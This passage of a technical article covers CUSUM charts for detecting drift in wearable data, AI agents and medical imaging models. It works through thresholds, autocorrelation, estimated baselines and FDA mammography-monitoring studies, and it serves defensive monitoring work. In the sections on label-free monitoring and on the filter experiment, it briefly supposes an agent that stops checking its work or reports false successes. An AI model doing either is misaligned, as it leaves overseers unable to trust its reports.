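| 100 | 9 | 9.6 | 19.5 |
| 1,000 | about 1 | 11.9 | 24.1 |

An eleventh channel adds only about 0.2 observations to the delay, so a channel is worth including if it has a reasonable chance of showing a change that the others would not. The last row also applies to the company with a thousand agents. Raising h to 11.9 would reduce its false alarms from 53 a day to one every 19 days, and would increase the detection delay from a fifth of a day's work to about half a day's. If the channels are positively correlated, their false alarms tend to coincide, and a smaller increase in h is enough.

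False alarms were a practical problem in a pilot study of cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs. Le Roux, Ursino and colleagues gave 36 patients in France devices to use at home, hoping to detect flare-ups (exacerbations) early (*Home-Based Connected Devices Combined With Statistical Process Control*, 2024). Each patient had a separate CUSUM chart for each of five indicators. The researchers set the thresholds from three months of measurements, leaving out any flare-ups. The clinical teams could then change a threshold, for instance if it caused very frequent and unjustified alerts, and they considered all the indicators together when doing so.

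| Indicator | Alerts in 12 months | Alerts within three days of a flare-up |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 121 | 4 |
| Sleep | 102 | 0 |
| Oxygen saturation | 70 | 3 |
| Lung function | 51 | 0 |
| Weight | 43 | 0 |

Only 7 of the 387 alerts, or 1.8 percent, fell within the seven-day windows around the 33 flare-ups. Alerts on random dates would have done about as well, because those windows covered at least 2.5 percent of the days for the 25 patients who began the monitoring year.

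The charts gave an alert for every 16 measurements on average, whereas a two-sided chart with k = 0.5 and h = 4 would give a false alarm about every 169 measurements. Some of the alerts may have been repeats from the same episode, but the thresholds still look far too low, even after the clinicians' changes. Missing data was also a problem. Patients were supposed to take two or three measurements a week, but on average they took fewer than one. The median number of flare-ups fell during the study, but without a control group, the study can't show that the alerts were the reason.

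### Learning a baseline from a window

The simplest way to learn a baseline is to calculate the mean and standard deviation over a reference period, as the smartwatch detector does. In *A Comprehensive Review of Computational Models for Longitudinal Wearable Sensor Data Analysis*, Lago (2024) calls a set of such averages, one for each time of day, a template curve, and considers the choice of period the main difficulty. A single curve also does not capture the difference between a Monday and a Sunday, but with a separate curve for each day of the week, a 28-day window would provide only four values for each hourly average.

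Martin and colleagues tested whether the window should include the most recent days, which may already be abnormal. Leaving them out worked better whenever the channels were correlated. Including them helped mainly when the variance changed, the channels were uncorrelated and there were fewer than about 21 days of data, so each day mattered more.

Rimoldi, De Vecchi and colleagues (2026) went to the other extreme, with a window of one second. In *An Algorithm for On-Sensor Agnostic Detection of Changes in Human Activity*, they wanted to save battery power by running an activity-recognition network only when the wearer's activity changed. They tested CUSUM as the trigger on recordings from smart glasses, a smartwatch and a phone, with a warm-up of 26 samples. It detected 91 to 94 percent of the changes, but settings chosen by hand did not suit both kinds of change, those between still postures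 and those that involved movement.

Their own method detected 97 to 98 percent of the changes, but it also triggered falsely in about a quarter of the windows without a change. It compares two-dimensional histograms of the signal, so it can respond to a change in the pattern of movement even if the average stays the same. The comparison slightly disadvantages CUSUM, because one second of walking contains only a step or two and makes a poor baseline.

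### Learning the whole distribution

A binned density also captures more than the average. Lau, Tay and Veeravalli (2018), in *A Binning Approach to Quickest Change Detection with Unknown Post-Change Distribution*, divide the range of the baseline data into N bins that each hold an equal share of the data. Their detector estimates each bin's new share from the observations since the last reset. Each observation then adds to a running total the logarithm of the ratio between its bin's estimated share and the baseline share, 1/N. An observation in a bin whose estimated share is twice the baseline adds ln 2, or about 0.69.

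This approach needs enough baseline data to place the bins, but no examples of the change. In a simulation with an ARL of 500, it detected a doubling of the standard deviation after 21.5 observations on average, compared with 75.3 for a method designed for shifts in the mean. It also detected a change from a normal distribution to a differently shaped one with the same mean and variance, but that took about 154 observations.

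Lau and colleagues then applied it to WISDM, a public dataset of accelerometer recordings from 29 people who carried a phone in a front trouser pocket. They used the 45 occasions when someone switched from walking to another activity, and learned each baseline from the first half of the walk. They charted the overall size of the acceleration rather than each of its three directions separately. With 32 bins and a threshold set for an ARL of 6,000, the average detection delay was about 30 samples.

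At 20 samples a second, this means a delay of 1.5 seconds and a false alarm every five minutes. The false alarm figure is doubtful because it assumes that the samples are i.i.d., but walking is a regular cycle, so each sample depends strongly on the one before. The test was also fairly easy, since each baseline came from the same person on the same walk.

Binning becomes impractical with many channels. Eight bins per channel make 512 combinations for three channels and more than a billion for ten, far more than any reference period could fill.

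### Learning to predict

To handle more channels, the analyst can train a model on normal data to predict each observation from earlier ones or from the circumstances, then chart the residuals. A heart rate of 140 would then produce a small residual during a run but a large one at rest. For an agent, a model that predicts the number of tool calls from the type of task could remove much of the shift that occurs when the sales team takes over from the accountants.

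*Stacked Residuals of Dynamic Layers for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2022) combines a predictor of this kind with a cumulative sum. The distributions of the residuals are unknown, so it estimates their likelihood ratio directly from the data.

The training data must be plentiful and come from periods that were actually normal. *An Explainable Anomaly Detection Framework for Monitoring Depression and Anxiety* (2025) trained a neural network to compress and reconstruct seven days of sleep, step counts and resting heart rate, using only periods that counted as normal. A large reconstruction error suggests that something has changed. The study did not use CUSUM, but the errors could serve as its input. However, the study did not record participants' illnesses, travel or workload, so the network may have learned to treat some of their effects as normal.

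### Learning the likelihood ratio

If examples from after the change are available, a network can learn the log-likelihood ratio itself. Moustakides and Basioti (2019), in *Training Neural Networks for Likelihood/Density Ratio Estimation*, train a network with output u(x) to minimise the average of e^(u/2) over normal samples plus the average of e^(−u/2) over samples from after the change. For any given x, the quantity to minimise is

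f0(x) e^(u/2) + f1(x) e^(−u/2)

Setting its derivative with respect to u equal to zero gives e^u = f1(x)/f0(x), so the best possible output is the log-likelihood ratio. The output can go directly into Page's recursion.

Moustakides and Basioti tested this on simulated data in which values were independent before the change and each depended on the previous one afterwards. With 2,500 training samples from each side of the change, the detector performed almost as well as a CUSUM that used the true distributions. With 500 from each side, it performed much worse, which they attribute to a lack of rare values in the smaller sample.

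*Automatic Change-Point Detection in Time Series via Deep Learning* (2022) proves that the CUSUM test for a change in the mean of a fixed stretch of data can be written as a small neural network. Given enough training examples, a network that is at least as flexible should therefore detect such changes at least as well as CUSUM.

Those examples are hard to get. The operator of an agent could create some by deliberately changing the prompt or the model, but the network would learn the ratio only for those changes. If the agent drifted in some other way, the network's output might average below zero, in which case the total would keep returning to zero however long the drift lasted.

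## Correlated data and estimated baselines

Most of the ARLs and delays given so far are for independent observations and an exactly known baseline. Neither condition holds for a smartwatch or an agent. When both hold, a one-sided chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5 has an ARL of 938. Moderate correlation between neighbouring observations cuts this to about 100, and a slightly wrong estimate of the baseline mean can, on its own, cut the 938 by more than half.

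### Where the correlation comes from

Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with its own earlier values. *Model Based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues, 2019) attributes it to fast sampling, since a disturbance affects several readings if they come faster than it fades. A stressful meeting can raise heart rate for two or three consecutive hourly values. An agent that opens the wrong file at step 3 may make needless tool calls at steps 4 to 8. Whole tasks can also be correlated, because the agent keeps notes or a user sends ten similar requests in a row.

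The simplest model is a first-order autoregression:

x(t) = φx(t−1) + e(t)

Here e(t) is fresh, independent noise and φ is the correlation between neighbours. With φ = 0.5, observations two steps apart have a correlation of 0.25, and those three steps apart 0.125. CUSUM adds observations up, so its false alarms depend on the variance of sums. For independent observations with variance 1, a sum of n has variance n. In the correlated series, the variance of a long sum, divided by n, approaches

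1 + 2(0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) = 3

This is the long-run variance. Tripling it makes sums wander about 1.7 times as far by chance, even though individual observations look the same as before.

### The effect on false alarms

In the 1970s, the statisticians Johnson and Bagshaw approximated the running total by a diffusion, a continuous random movement with the same average step and long-run variance. Byrd (1980), in *A Review of CUSUM Sequential Control Procedures*, sets out their formula. With Siegmund's allowance for overshoot added, and v for the long-run variance, it is

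ARL ≈ v(e^(−2Δb/v) + 2Δb/v − 1) / (2Δ²)

With v = 1 this is Siegmund's approximation. With v = 3, the ARL of 938 falls to about 29.

The true figure is probably not that low. For a chart with φ = 0.5, Johnson and Bagshaw's formula gave an ARL of 102, but Byrd's simulation gave an average of 182. One reason is that when the total returns to zero, the last observation was usually low, so the next is likely to be low too. This keeps the total at zero for longer than the diffusion approximation predicts. If we increase b until the formula matches Byrd's simulation and make the same correction to the running example, its ARL is about 100. False alarms would then be about nine times as frequent as the operator expected.

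Stronger correlation causes more false alarms. Lee (2011), in *New Control Charts for Monitoring Univariate Autocorrelated Processes and High-Dimensional Profiles*, simulated a two-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and a threshold set for an ARL of 10,000. With φ = 0.7, the ARL was 74. A Shewhart chart on the same data had an ARL of about 11,000, close to its target, because it does not accumulate observations. But it needed 656 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

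The direct remedy is to raise the threshold. In the running example, h has to rise to about 11 to restore the ARL of 938, which increases the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10 observations to about 24. Johnson and Bagshaw found that the best allowance is still half the shift, so k can stay as it is. For series that also contain independent measurement error, *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997) provides tables for choosing the settings.

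### Charting the residuals

A second remedy is to predict each observation from the previous one and chart the residual, x(t) − φx(t−1). If the model is right, the residuals are independent and the ordinary thresholds apply. However, a sustained shift looks smaller in the residuals than in the original data. As Larsen and colleagues explain, when the mean rises by δ, the first residual rises by the full δ because the prediction still reflects the old level. Later predictions include part of the rise, so later residuals rise by only (1 − φ)δ.

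The residuals also have a smaller standard deviation than the observations, which partly offsets this. A shift of one standard deviation in the original series moves the residuals as follows.

| Correlation between neighbours, φ | First residual after the shift, in its own standard deviations | Later residuals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 | 1.40 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 0.23 |

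With φ = 0.9, the later residuals average 0.23, below the allowance of 0.5. The total therefore tends to fall back to zero after the first jump, and the average wait for an alarm is roughly 150 observations.

A smaller allowance recovers much of the loss. For φ = 0.5, the residual chart could use k = 0.29 and h = 7.65, which keeps the ARL at 938 and gives a delay of about 24, the same as the chart of raw observations with a higher threshold. *Cusum charts for monitoring an autocorrelated process* (Lu and Reynolds, 2001) similarly found that the raw chart did as well as the residual chart except when the correlation was high and the shift large. In that case the first residual after the shift can set off the alarm alone. With φ = 0.9, a shift of three standard deviations in the observations moves that residual by nearly seven of its own standard deviations.

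A learned baseline can hide drift in the same way. If a network predicts the number of tool calls an agent will make based on the agent's last ten tasks, it will soon predict the drifted number, and the residuals will shrink. Predicting from the task description alone avoids this, but doesn't remove any correlation caused by the agent's memory.

The more general method replaces the ordinary likelihood ratio with a conditional one, which compares how probable each observation is, given everything before it, with and without a change. In 1998, Tze Leung Lai extended Lorden's result to this case, showing that CUSUM with conditional ratios is close to optimal for long ARLs under certain conditions. For a shift of one standard deviation with φ = 0.5, each observation after the first adds 1/6 to the total on average, compared with 1/2 for independent data, because correlated observations partly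 repeat each other. Detection at a long ARL therefore takes about three times as long, whatever the method.

Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, tested both methods on first-order autoregressive data and found CUSUM slightly better than Shiryaev-Roberts, which adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible change-points instead of taking the largest, as CUSUM does. They also found that the change is hardest to detect when the correlation after it takes one particular value.

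All of these methods need a correct model of the dependence. Lee tested a chart that Lu and Reynolds had designed for one type of correlated, normally distributed series. On such data, the chart's ARL was 10,001, against a target of 10,000. On a series with similar correlation but a skewed distribution, the ARL fell to 6,450. Ignoring the correlation causes a much larger error, so an imperfect model may still be worth using.

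### Averaging in batches

Batching needs no detailed model. The operator averages each batch of, say, ten observations and charts the averages. With φ = 0.5, neighbouring averages have a correlation of only 0.08, and a shift of one standard deviation in the observations becomes a shift of almost two standard deviations in the averages. With new settings for k and h, the delay is a little over two batches, so batching adds almost no delay for a shift of this size. It adds more for large shifts, because the alarm has to wait for the batch to end. NightSignal, the smartwatch rule that averages heart rate over a night, has the same trade-off.

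Lee also tested a chart that combines small batches with a threshold based on the long-run variance, without assuming a particular distribution. Its ARL stayed above the target of 10,000 on both series, at 11,918 and 11,622. It was slower to detect a shift of one standard deviation, taking about 190 and 201 observations, compared with 125 and 123 for the model-based chart. The simulation supplied the exact long-run variance, but in practice the operator has to estimate it, which Lee notes can be much harder than estimating the mean.

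### A baseline learned from 100 observations

If the observations are independent but the operator estimates their mean from n reference observations, the estimate has a standard error of 1/√n standard deviations, which is 0.1 for n = 100. There is about a one in six chance that the true mean is at least one standard error above the estimate. If it is 0.1 above, every observation looks 0.1 too high, and the ARL falls from 938 to about 415. If it is 0.2 above, the ARL falls to about 198.

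| Reference observations | Standard error | ARL if the true mean is one standard error above the estimate | ARL if it is one standard error below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 198 | 5,700 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 415 | 2,260 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 619 | 1,450 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 720 | 1,230 |

The errors in the last column reduce false alarms, but they also slow detection. If the true mean is 0.2 below the estimate, the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation rises from 10 observations to 15.

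The standard deviation also has to be estimated. With 100 observations, its standard error is about 7 percent, and an estimate 7 percent too low would cut the ARL to about 500 even if the mean were exact. Correlation makes the estimates worse. With φ = 0.5, the mean of 100 observations has a standard error of 0.17, about the same as the mean of 33 independent observations.

When a fleet of agents shares a baseline, any error in it affects every agent. The company with a thousand agents expected about 53 false alarms a day at h = 5. If all of them use one validated profile whose mean is 0.1 too low, the company will get about 120 a day until somebody corrects the profile.

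Averaging over possible reference samples hides this risk. For samples of 100 observations, the average ARL is about 1,400, well above 938, because some samples produce extremely long ARLs. But half of the charts have an ARL below 938. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) likewise notes that estimated limits can cause more early false alarms even when the average run length rises. It suggests choosing a minimum acceptable ARL and the share of reference samples that may give a lower one.

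### How much reference data is enough

*Effects of Parameter Estimation on Control Chart Properties* (Jensen, Jones-Farmer and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the research on estimated baselines. Lee cites its recommendation to update the limits as more data become available. For an agent, the safest way to get more data is to run the approved version again, since live data may already include drift.

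Published reference sample sizes vary with the chart and with how much error the operator can accept. Lombard and Hawkins (2019), in *CUSUM Average Run Length*, write that a chart with estimated values behaves differently from one with known values unless the reference sample has many hundreds of readings. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) recommends at least 100 small groups of measurements for short production runs when the false alarm guarantee is strict. But Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, found that estimation error had a substantial effect even with 1,000 observations, on a chart with k = 0.5 and an intended ARL of 100. Few operators will run an agent through 1,000 test tasks before approving it, so most will have to allow for the error.

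### Wider thresholds from resampled data

Gandy and Kvaløy's own remedy is to raise the threshold by an amount that depends on the reference sample. They use the bootstrap, which draws many artificial samples from the original one. For each artificial sample, they re-estimate the mean and calculate how much the threshold would have to change to allow for the error. They then choose an adjustment large enough for 90 percent of the artificial samples, which gives the chart about a 90 percent chance of having at least the intended ARL.

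In the running example, with 100 reference observations and a known standard deviation, this means raising h from 5 to about 6.3. If the estimated mean is right, the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation grows from 10 observations to 13. The longer delay seems worth accepting to guard against a chart with more than twice the expected false alarms.

Gandy and Kvaløy resample single observations, which is correct for independent data but would destroy any autocorrelation. Block resampling keeps most of it by drawing stretches of consecutive observations. The operator joins these blocks at random into long artificial series that contain no change, runs the chart on them and raises the threshold h until false alarms are rare enough. Re-estimating the baseline from each of many artificial reference samples also accounts for the error in the estimated baseline. The blocks have to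 be much longer than the correlation lasts. With φ = 0.5, the correlation is negligible after ten observations, so blocks of 50 would preserve most of it.

The method needs a long record. The smartwatch detector's 28-day baseline would provide only 28 one-day blocks, and its 672 hourly values are fewer than the 938 observations intended between false alarms. Resampling also can't produce normal behaviour that the record doesn't contain, such as how an agent handles tasks it receives only at the end of the financial year.

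### Self-starting charts

Hawkins proposed a way to start with almost no reference data in 1987. A self-starting CUSUM compares each observation with the mean and standard deviation of all earlier ones, then adds it to them. Lombard and Hawkins give the steps for normally distributed data. For the nth observation, first calculate

W = (x − mean of the first n−1) / (standard deviation of the first n−1)

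Early values of W vary more than standard normal ones because they rely on rough estimates of the mean and standard deviation. The chart therefore multiplies W by √((n−1)/n), finds the result's percentile in Student's t distribution with n−2 degrees of freedom, and replaces W with the standard normal value at that percentile. Suppose an agent's first ten tasks average six tool calls with a standard deviation of two, and the eleventh takes nine. Then n is 11 and W is (9 − 6)/2 = 1.5, which the correction reduces to about 1.32. The corrected values are independent and exactly standard normal, so the usual k and h give the usual ARL.

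Quesenberry's *On Properties of Q-Charts for Variables* studied charts based on the same idea. CUSUM was one of the two versions most sensitive to lasting shifts, while the usual test for a single point beyond three standard deviations was generally poor.

Researchers have disputed whether self-starting charts solve the problem of estimation. Keefe, Woodall and Jones-Farmer argued in 2015 that they do not, because the ARL still depends on the first few readings, which differ between users. Lombard and Hawkins reply that this is true only if a user reuses the same first readings after each alarm. The method requires fresh readings, and the run length averaged over many restarts is then exactly the intended ARL.

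Both sides are right about the case they describe. An operator who approves an agent once and keeps its validated profile also keeps that profile's error, however well other profiles would have done on average. Gandy and Kvaløy consider this the usual case, because people seldom re-estimate the baseline after an alarm. Re-estimating an agent's baseline after a true alarm is also risky, because the new readings would come from the drifted agent.

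A self-starting chart also absorbs a change into its baseline if it doesn't detect the change quickly. Suppose the mean rises by one standard deviation after 20 observations. After another 20, half of the data behind the estimated mean come from after the change, so the visible shift is only 0.5 standard deviations, no more than the allowance. By then the total has gained about 4 on average, which is short of the threshold of 5, so in many runs the chart would miss the change and then treat the new level as normal. With 100 observations before the change, the visible shift would still be 0.83 after 20 more. If the agent was already off its validated profile when monitoring began, a self-starting chart can't detect that.

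The exact ARL also requires independent, normally distributed data. Lombard and Hawkins point to charts that need neither normality nor an estimated baseline, because they use only the rank of each observation among the earlier ones.

### Regular cycles and unexpected kinds of change

A daily or weekly cycle makes neighbouring observations similar too, but the operator can predict it. If an agent handles 50 tasks a day and Monday's tasks need one standard deviation more tool calls, a chart with a single baseline will usually raise an alarm on Monday morning. A separate baseline for each weekday removes the weekly cycle, but a baseline estimated from only four values has a standard error of half a standard deviation, which is as large as the allowance.

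A wrong guess about the distribution after the change is less harmful in one respect, because the rate of false alarms depends only on the baseline, k and h. What suffers is detection. If the true distribution after the change is g, the log-likelihood ratio has an average of

D(g‖f0) − D(g‖f1)

The total therefore rises steadily only if g is closer, in KL divergence, to the assumed f1 than to the baseline f0. If a chart is designed to detect a rise of one standard deviation, a lasting rise of 0.4 standard deviations does not meet this condition, and the average delay before an alarm is about 60 observations.

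The size of the shift may also vary over time. Han and Tsung (2005), in *Comparison of the Cuscore, GLRT and CUSUM Control Charts*, note that this often happens in autocorrelated processes and in those with feedback control. An agent that checks its own work has a kind of feedback. After a faulty tool update, its error rate might jump and then fall as it learns to work around the fault. The CUSUM total could then fall back to zero without reaching the threshold, even though the fault remains.

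## A mammography AI monitored with CUSUM

A model that reads mammograms (breast X-rays) fits the assumptions of CUSUM theory better than an agent does. It scores each woman's images with no memory of earlier ones, and testers can measure its accuracy before they approve it. However, imaging equipment, protocols and patient populations vary over time and between sites, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, notes in *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring*. FDA researchers have therefore tested whether CUSUM can detect when such a model departs from its validated profile.

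### The filter experiment

Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models*, ran the winning model from a breast-cancer detection contest on the Emory Breast Imaging Dataset (EMBED). They used one exam from each of 12,800 women whose mammograms showed no cancer. They charted specificity, the share of cancer-free exams that the model correctly calls negative. Charting sensitivity, the share of cancers that it detects, was impractical because a screening population contains so few cancers.

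Each run of the experiment lasted 120 simulated days, with 100 randomly chosen exams a day. For the first 60 days the model received the original images. After that it received images treated with a median filter, which reduces noise by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours. A hospital might well introduce such a filter without thinking about its AI. The baseline specificity was 0.837, with a standard deviation of 0.025, and the filter raised it to 0.876, a shift of about 1.6 standard deviations. A two-sided CUSUM gave these results over 1,000 runs:

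| k | h | Average delay, days | Delay expected from theory, days | Days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 285 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.1 | 5.3 | 990 |
| 1 | 4 | 7.1 | 8.2 | 14,979 |
| 1 | 5 | 8.9 | 10.2 | no false alarms |

The observed delays are a little over a day shorter than the theoretical ones in every row. Most of this difference is probably because an alarm on the first day of filtered images counts as an observed delay of zero.

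The false alarm figures are less certain. No run had more than 60 days before the change, so Prathapan and colleagues divided the total number of days observed by the number of runs with a false alarm. The 990-day figure comes from about 60 such runs, and the 14,979-day figure from only four. For independent, normally distributed data, Siegmund's approximation gives 169 days at h = 4 and 469 at h = 5, so these charts went longer between false alarms than theory predicts. The short runs explain part of the gap, since a chart that starts at zero seldom reaches the threshold in its first few days. Each run also used 12,000 of the 12,800 exams without repeating any, so a string of unusually good days left slightly worse exams for later, which held the totals down. A hospital with a constant supply of new patients should plan on the theoretical figures.

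The filter that set off these alarms improved specificity, cutting false positives from 16.3 to 12.4 per 100 cancer-free exams. An operator who ran only the downward chart would have had no warning of the change. But the test contained no cancers, so it can't show whether the filter also made the model miss more of them. It may have, because a median filter tends to remove small bright spots, which is how the tiny calcium deposits that can be an early sign of cancer appear on a mammogram. An unexpected improvement in an agent should also be investigated, because an agent that starts finishing tasks in fewer steps may have stopped checking its work.

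### Small shifts and odd distributions

In the first of the same paper's two experiments on simulated data, the mean of a normally distributed metric fell by 0.6 standard deviations. With k = 0.6 and h = 4, the average detection delay was 26.5 days, and with k = 1 it was 184. When k is 0.6, it equals the shift, so the CUSUM total has no upward trend after the change and reaches the threshold only through random variation. Siegmund's approximation gives a delay of 26.7 days for this case. Setting k to half the shift, 0.3, and raising h to about 6.9 would keep the same theoretical rate of false alarms and cut the delay to about 21 days.

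The other experiment used a small neural network and charted its AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The delays again agreed with theory to within about 10 percent, but raising h from 4 to 5 reduced false alarms less than expected. The time between them rose only from 468 to 474 days, whereas for the normal data it rose from 404 to 1,251. Occasional extreme days would have this effect, because a single one can push the total past either threshold.

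*Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) is more reassuring on this point. It reports that CUSUM can be robust to non-normal data when tuned to detect small shifts. This fits the usual explanation that a small k makes the chart rely on many observations instead of one. The paper also reports that with about 40 exams a day, suitable settings gave almost no false alarms in 60 days.

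### Settings from an acceptable false alarm rate

The FDA group has turned the method into a free tool called AIM-CU. According to the FDA's *AIM-CU documentation*, the tool computes the chart's parameters from an acceptable rate of false alarms and estimates the detection delay for a given shift. Users can also upload a file of the model's results for monitoring. Starting from the false alarm rate makes sense because a hospital is more likely to know how many alarms it can investigate than what value of h to choose.

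Suppose a hospital accepts one false alarm a year. With k = 0.5 and a two-sided chart, Siegmund's approximation gives h of about 4.75. The hospital could then expect to detect a shift of 1.5 standard deviations in about 5 days, a shift of 1 in about 10 days, and a shift of 0.5 in about 35 days. If 35 days is too slow, the hospital can accept more false alarms, choose a smaller k or average over more exams.

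AIM-CU's *Methods* lists the baseline mean and standard deviation among the parameters the calculation needs. Prathapan and colleagues name this as a limitation of CUSUM, because a new site has to collect data while the model is known to be working normally. In their test, they calculated the baseline mean from the full set of images, so it had almost none of the error that an estimate from a few weeks of data would have. The FDA states that using AIM-CU implies no endorsement and gives no advantage in regulatory decisions.

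### Random patients and real clinics

Averaging results from separate patients brings the data close to i.i.d. One woman's result doesn't affect the next one's, the model stays fixed, and the average of 100 results is roughly normal even though each result is either right or wrong. In the filter experiment, the random order of the exams also removed any trend or weekly pattern.

A real clinic has such patterns. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system at 12 screening sites in London, without letting it influence care. They reported large week-to-week variation in the women screened and the measured performance, which made drift hard to detect. More exams per day would not solve this, because if the women invited one week are older than usual, for example, that week's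 average shifts however many are screened, and CUSUM accumulates the difference.

In the same trial, the model's validated profile was out of date from the start. The team had set the threshold on data from 2016. In 2023, the model flagged 11.3 percent of women for recall for further tests at one screening service and 12.3 percent at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3 percent. The team reviewed the figures after about two weeks and adjusted the threshold. A CUSUM could have detected the problem sooner. The second service screened roughly 230 women per working day. With the model's 6.5 percent recall rate from the earlier retrospective study as the baseline, a chart with k = 0.5 and h = 4 would have raised an alarm there in about two days.

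Large, abrupt changes like this one occur in practice. de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, found that a software upgrade on the mammography equipment roughly tripled an AI's recall rate. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, the share of cases flagged at a single threshold ranged from 5.0 percent on Philips machines to 23.5 percent on Siemens ones, so replacing the machines could change the rate overnight. The filter experiment is good evidence that CUSUM can detect such events, but every simulated change happened in a single day and then lasted, so the experiment doesn't show whether CUSUM can detect gradual changes, such as an X-ray detector wearing out over two years or a population slowly ageing.

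### Monitoring without labels

Another drawback of specificity is that calculating it requires knowing which women are free of cancer. Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months to be sure. A radiologist's reading is available much sooner but may be wrong. The three-day delay in the filter experiment therefore starts only when the labels arrive.

The 2026 study by Prathapan and colleagues avoids the wait by charting the test negativity rate, the share of exams that the model classifies as negative. Calculating this rate requires only the model's output. CUSUM detected a shift of 1.5 standard deviations in an average of 5 days, with 293 days between false alarms.

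In screening, however, the negativity rate is almost entirely a measure of specificity. Suppose 0.8 percent of women have a detectable cancer and the model's sensitivity falls from 90 to 50 percent. The negativity rate then rises by only 0.32 percentage points, about an eighth of a standard deviation if the daily figure varies as much as specificity did in the filter experiment. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, a one-sided chart would take about 150 days on average to raise an alarm, compared with 338 if nothing had changed. A label-free chart can quickly detect a new scanner or filter, but the operator still needs some labelled cases to check for missed cancers. Similarly, a chart of how often an agent reports success could stay flat while more of those reports became false.

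The output rate also changes when the patient mix changes. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, partly correct for this with a risk-adjusted CUSUM. They applied it to two commercial products that detect abnormalities in chest X-rays. For each abnormality, a model fitted to baseline cases estimates the probability of a positive output from details such as the patient's age and sex. The chart adds up log-likelihood ratios that compare doubled odds of a positive output with the expected odds. If the expected probability is 10 percent, doubling the odds raises it to 18.2 percent, so a positive output adds ln(18.2/10), or 0.60, and a negative one subtracts 0.10. If the expected probability is 50 percent, a positive output adds only 0.29, because it is less surprising. A separate chart tests for a halving of the odds.

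On 898 X-rays from one British hospital trust, the charts signalled for four abnormalities. It is hard to tell whether any of these signals was real, because Luis and colleagues set each threshold by simulation to give about a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and did not correct for the number of charts. At that rate, 80 charts would produce about four signals by chance. Neither vendor updated its product during the study. The researchers lost the results from a second trust because the system deleted its raw data after 30 days, before they had extracted it.

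Another option that needs no labels is to monitor the images themselves, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* does with CUSUM. The chart can show that the images have changed, but not whether the model handles the change badly.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

A mammography model has no effect on whether a woman already has cancer, but many other medical models predict something that doctors then try to prevent. If a model flags a patient as having a high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the doctor may prescribe antibiotics and the patient may stay well. The record then shows a false alarm, so a good model appears to perform worse the more doctors act on its warnings.

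Scoring the model only on untreated patients, the obvious remedy, can fail. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*. Untreated patients are mostly those with a low predicted risk, and the mix changes as doctors come to trust the model more or less. The average error rate can therefore shift even if the model and the disease stay the same.

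Their solution is to monitor the outcome at each level of predicted risk. If 20 percent of untreated patients with a certain score used to fall ill, 20 percent still should, however many others with that score the doctors now treat. This holds under either of two conditions:

- Conditional exchangeability means that, among patients with the same prediction (and the same values of any other recorded variables in the analysis), the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. It fails if doctors act on something that nobody records, such as how ill a patient looks.
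- Time-constant selection bias allows doctors to use such unrecorded information, provided that the resulting difference between untreated patients and all patients stays the same over time at each level of predicted risk. It then cancels out when the chart compares later patients with earlier ones.

The chart is a score-based CUSUM. In its simplest form, each patient contributes their outcome (1 if they fall ill, 0 if they stay well) minus its expected probability. With an expected probability of 0.2, a patient who falls ill adds 0.8 and one who stays well subtracts 0.2. These contributions average to zero if the 0.2 is correct. The full version also multiplies the difference by the patient's predictors, such as the risk score, to detect changes that affect some patients more than others. Like Page's procedure, the chart takes the largest total over all possible change-points, but here the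 total can be positive or negative.

No allowance holds this total down, so Feng and colleagues use a threshold that changes over time. They simulate outcomes for the same sequence of patients as if nothing had changed, and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of simulated charts has crossed it by each date. This controls the chance of any false alarm, rather than the ARL, over the whole monitoring period. The method also accounts for error in the estimated baseline, though false alarms were still too frequent in simulations with a small baseline sample.

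Doctors' trust in the AI can still slow detection. In one simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50 percent. The change in risk was largest among these patients, but few of them remained in the untreated data, so the alarm came much later. In another, the doctors' habits changed at the same time as the disease, in a way that violated the second condition. This hid part of the shift and reduced the chance of detection by 30 percent.

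Feng and colleagues also used hospital records to test the chart on a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. They trained the model on patients from before the COVID-19 pandemic and started the chart in December 2019. The total began to climb around May 2020 and crossed the threshold late that year. They had allowed a 20 percent chance of a false alarm, so this is only moderate evidence of a change. The timing makes a real change plausible, but they list several possible causes, including different patients, the effects of the virus and a new policy on anti-nausea drugs. Patients counted as untreated if they received fewer than two of these drugs, so a change in who received one drug could alter the outcomes without any fault in the model.

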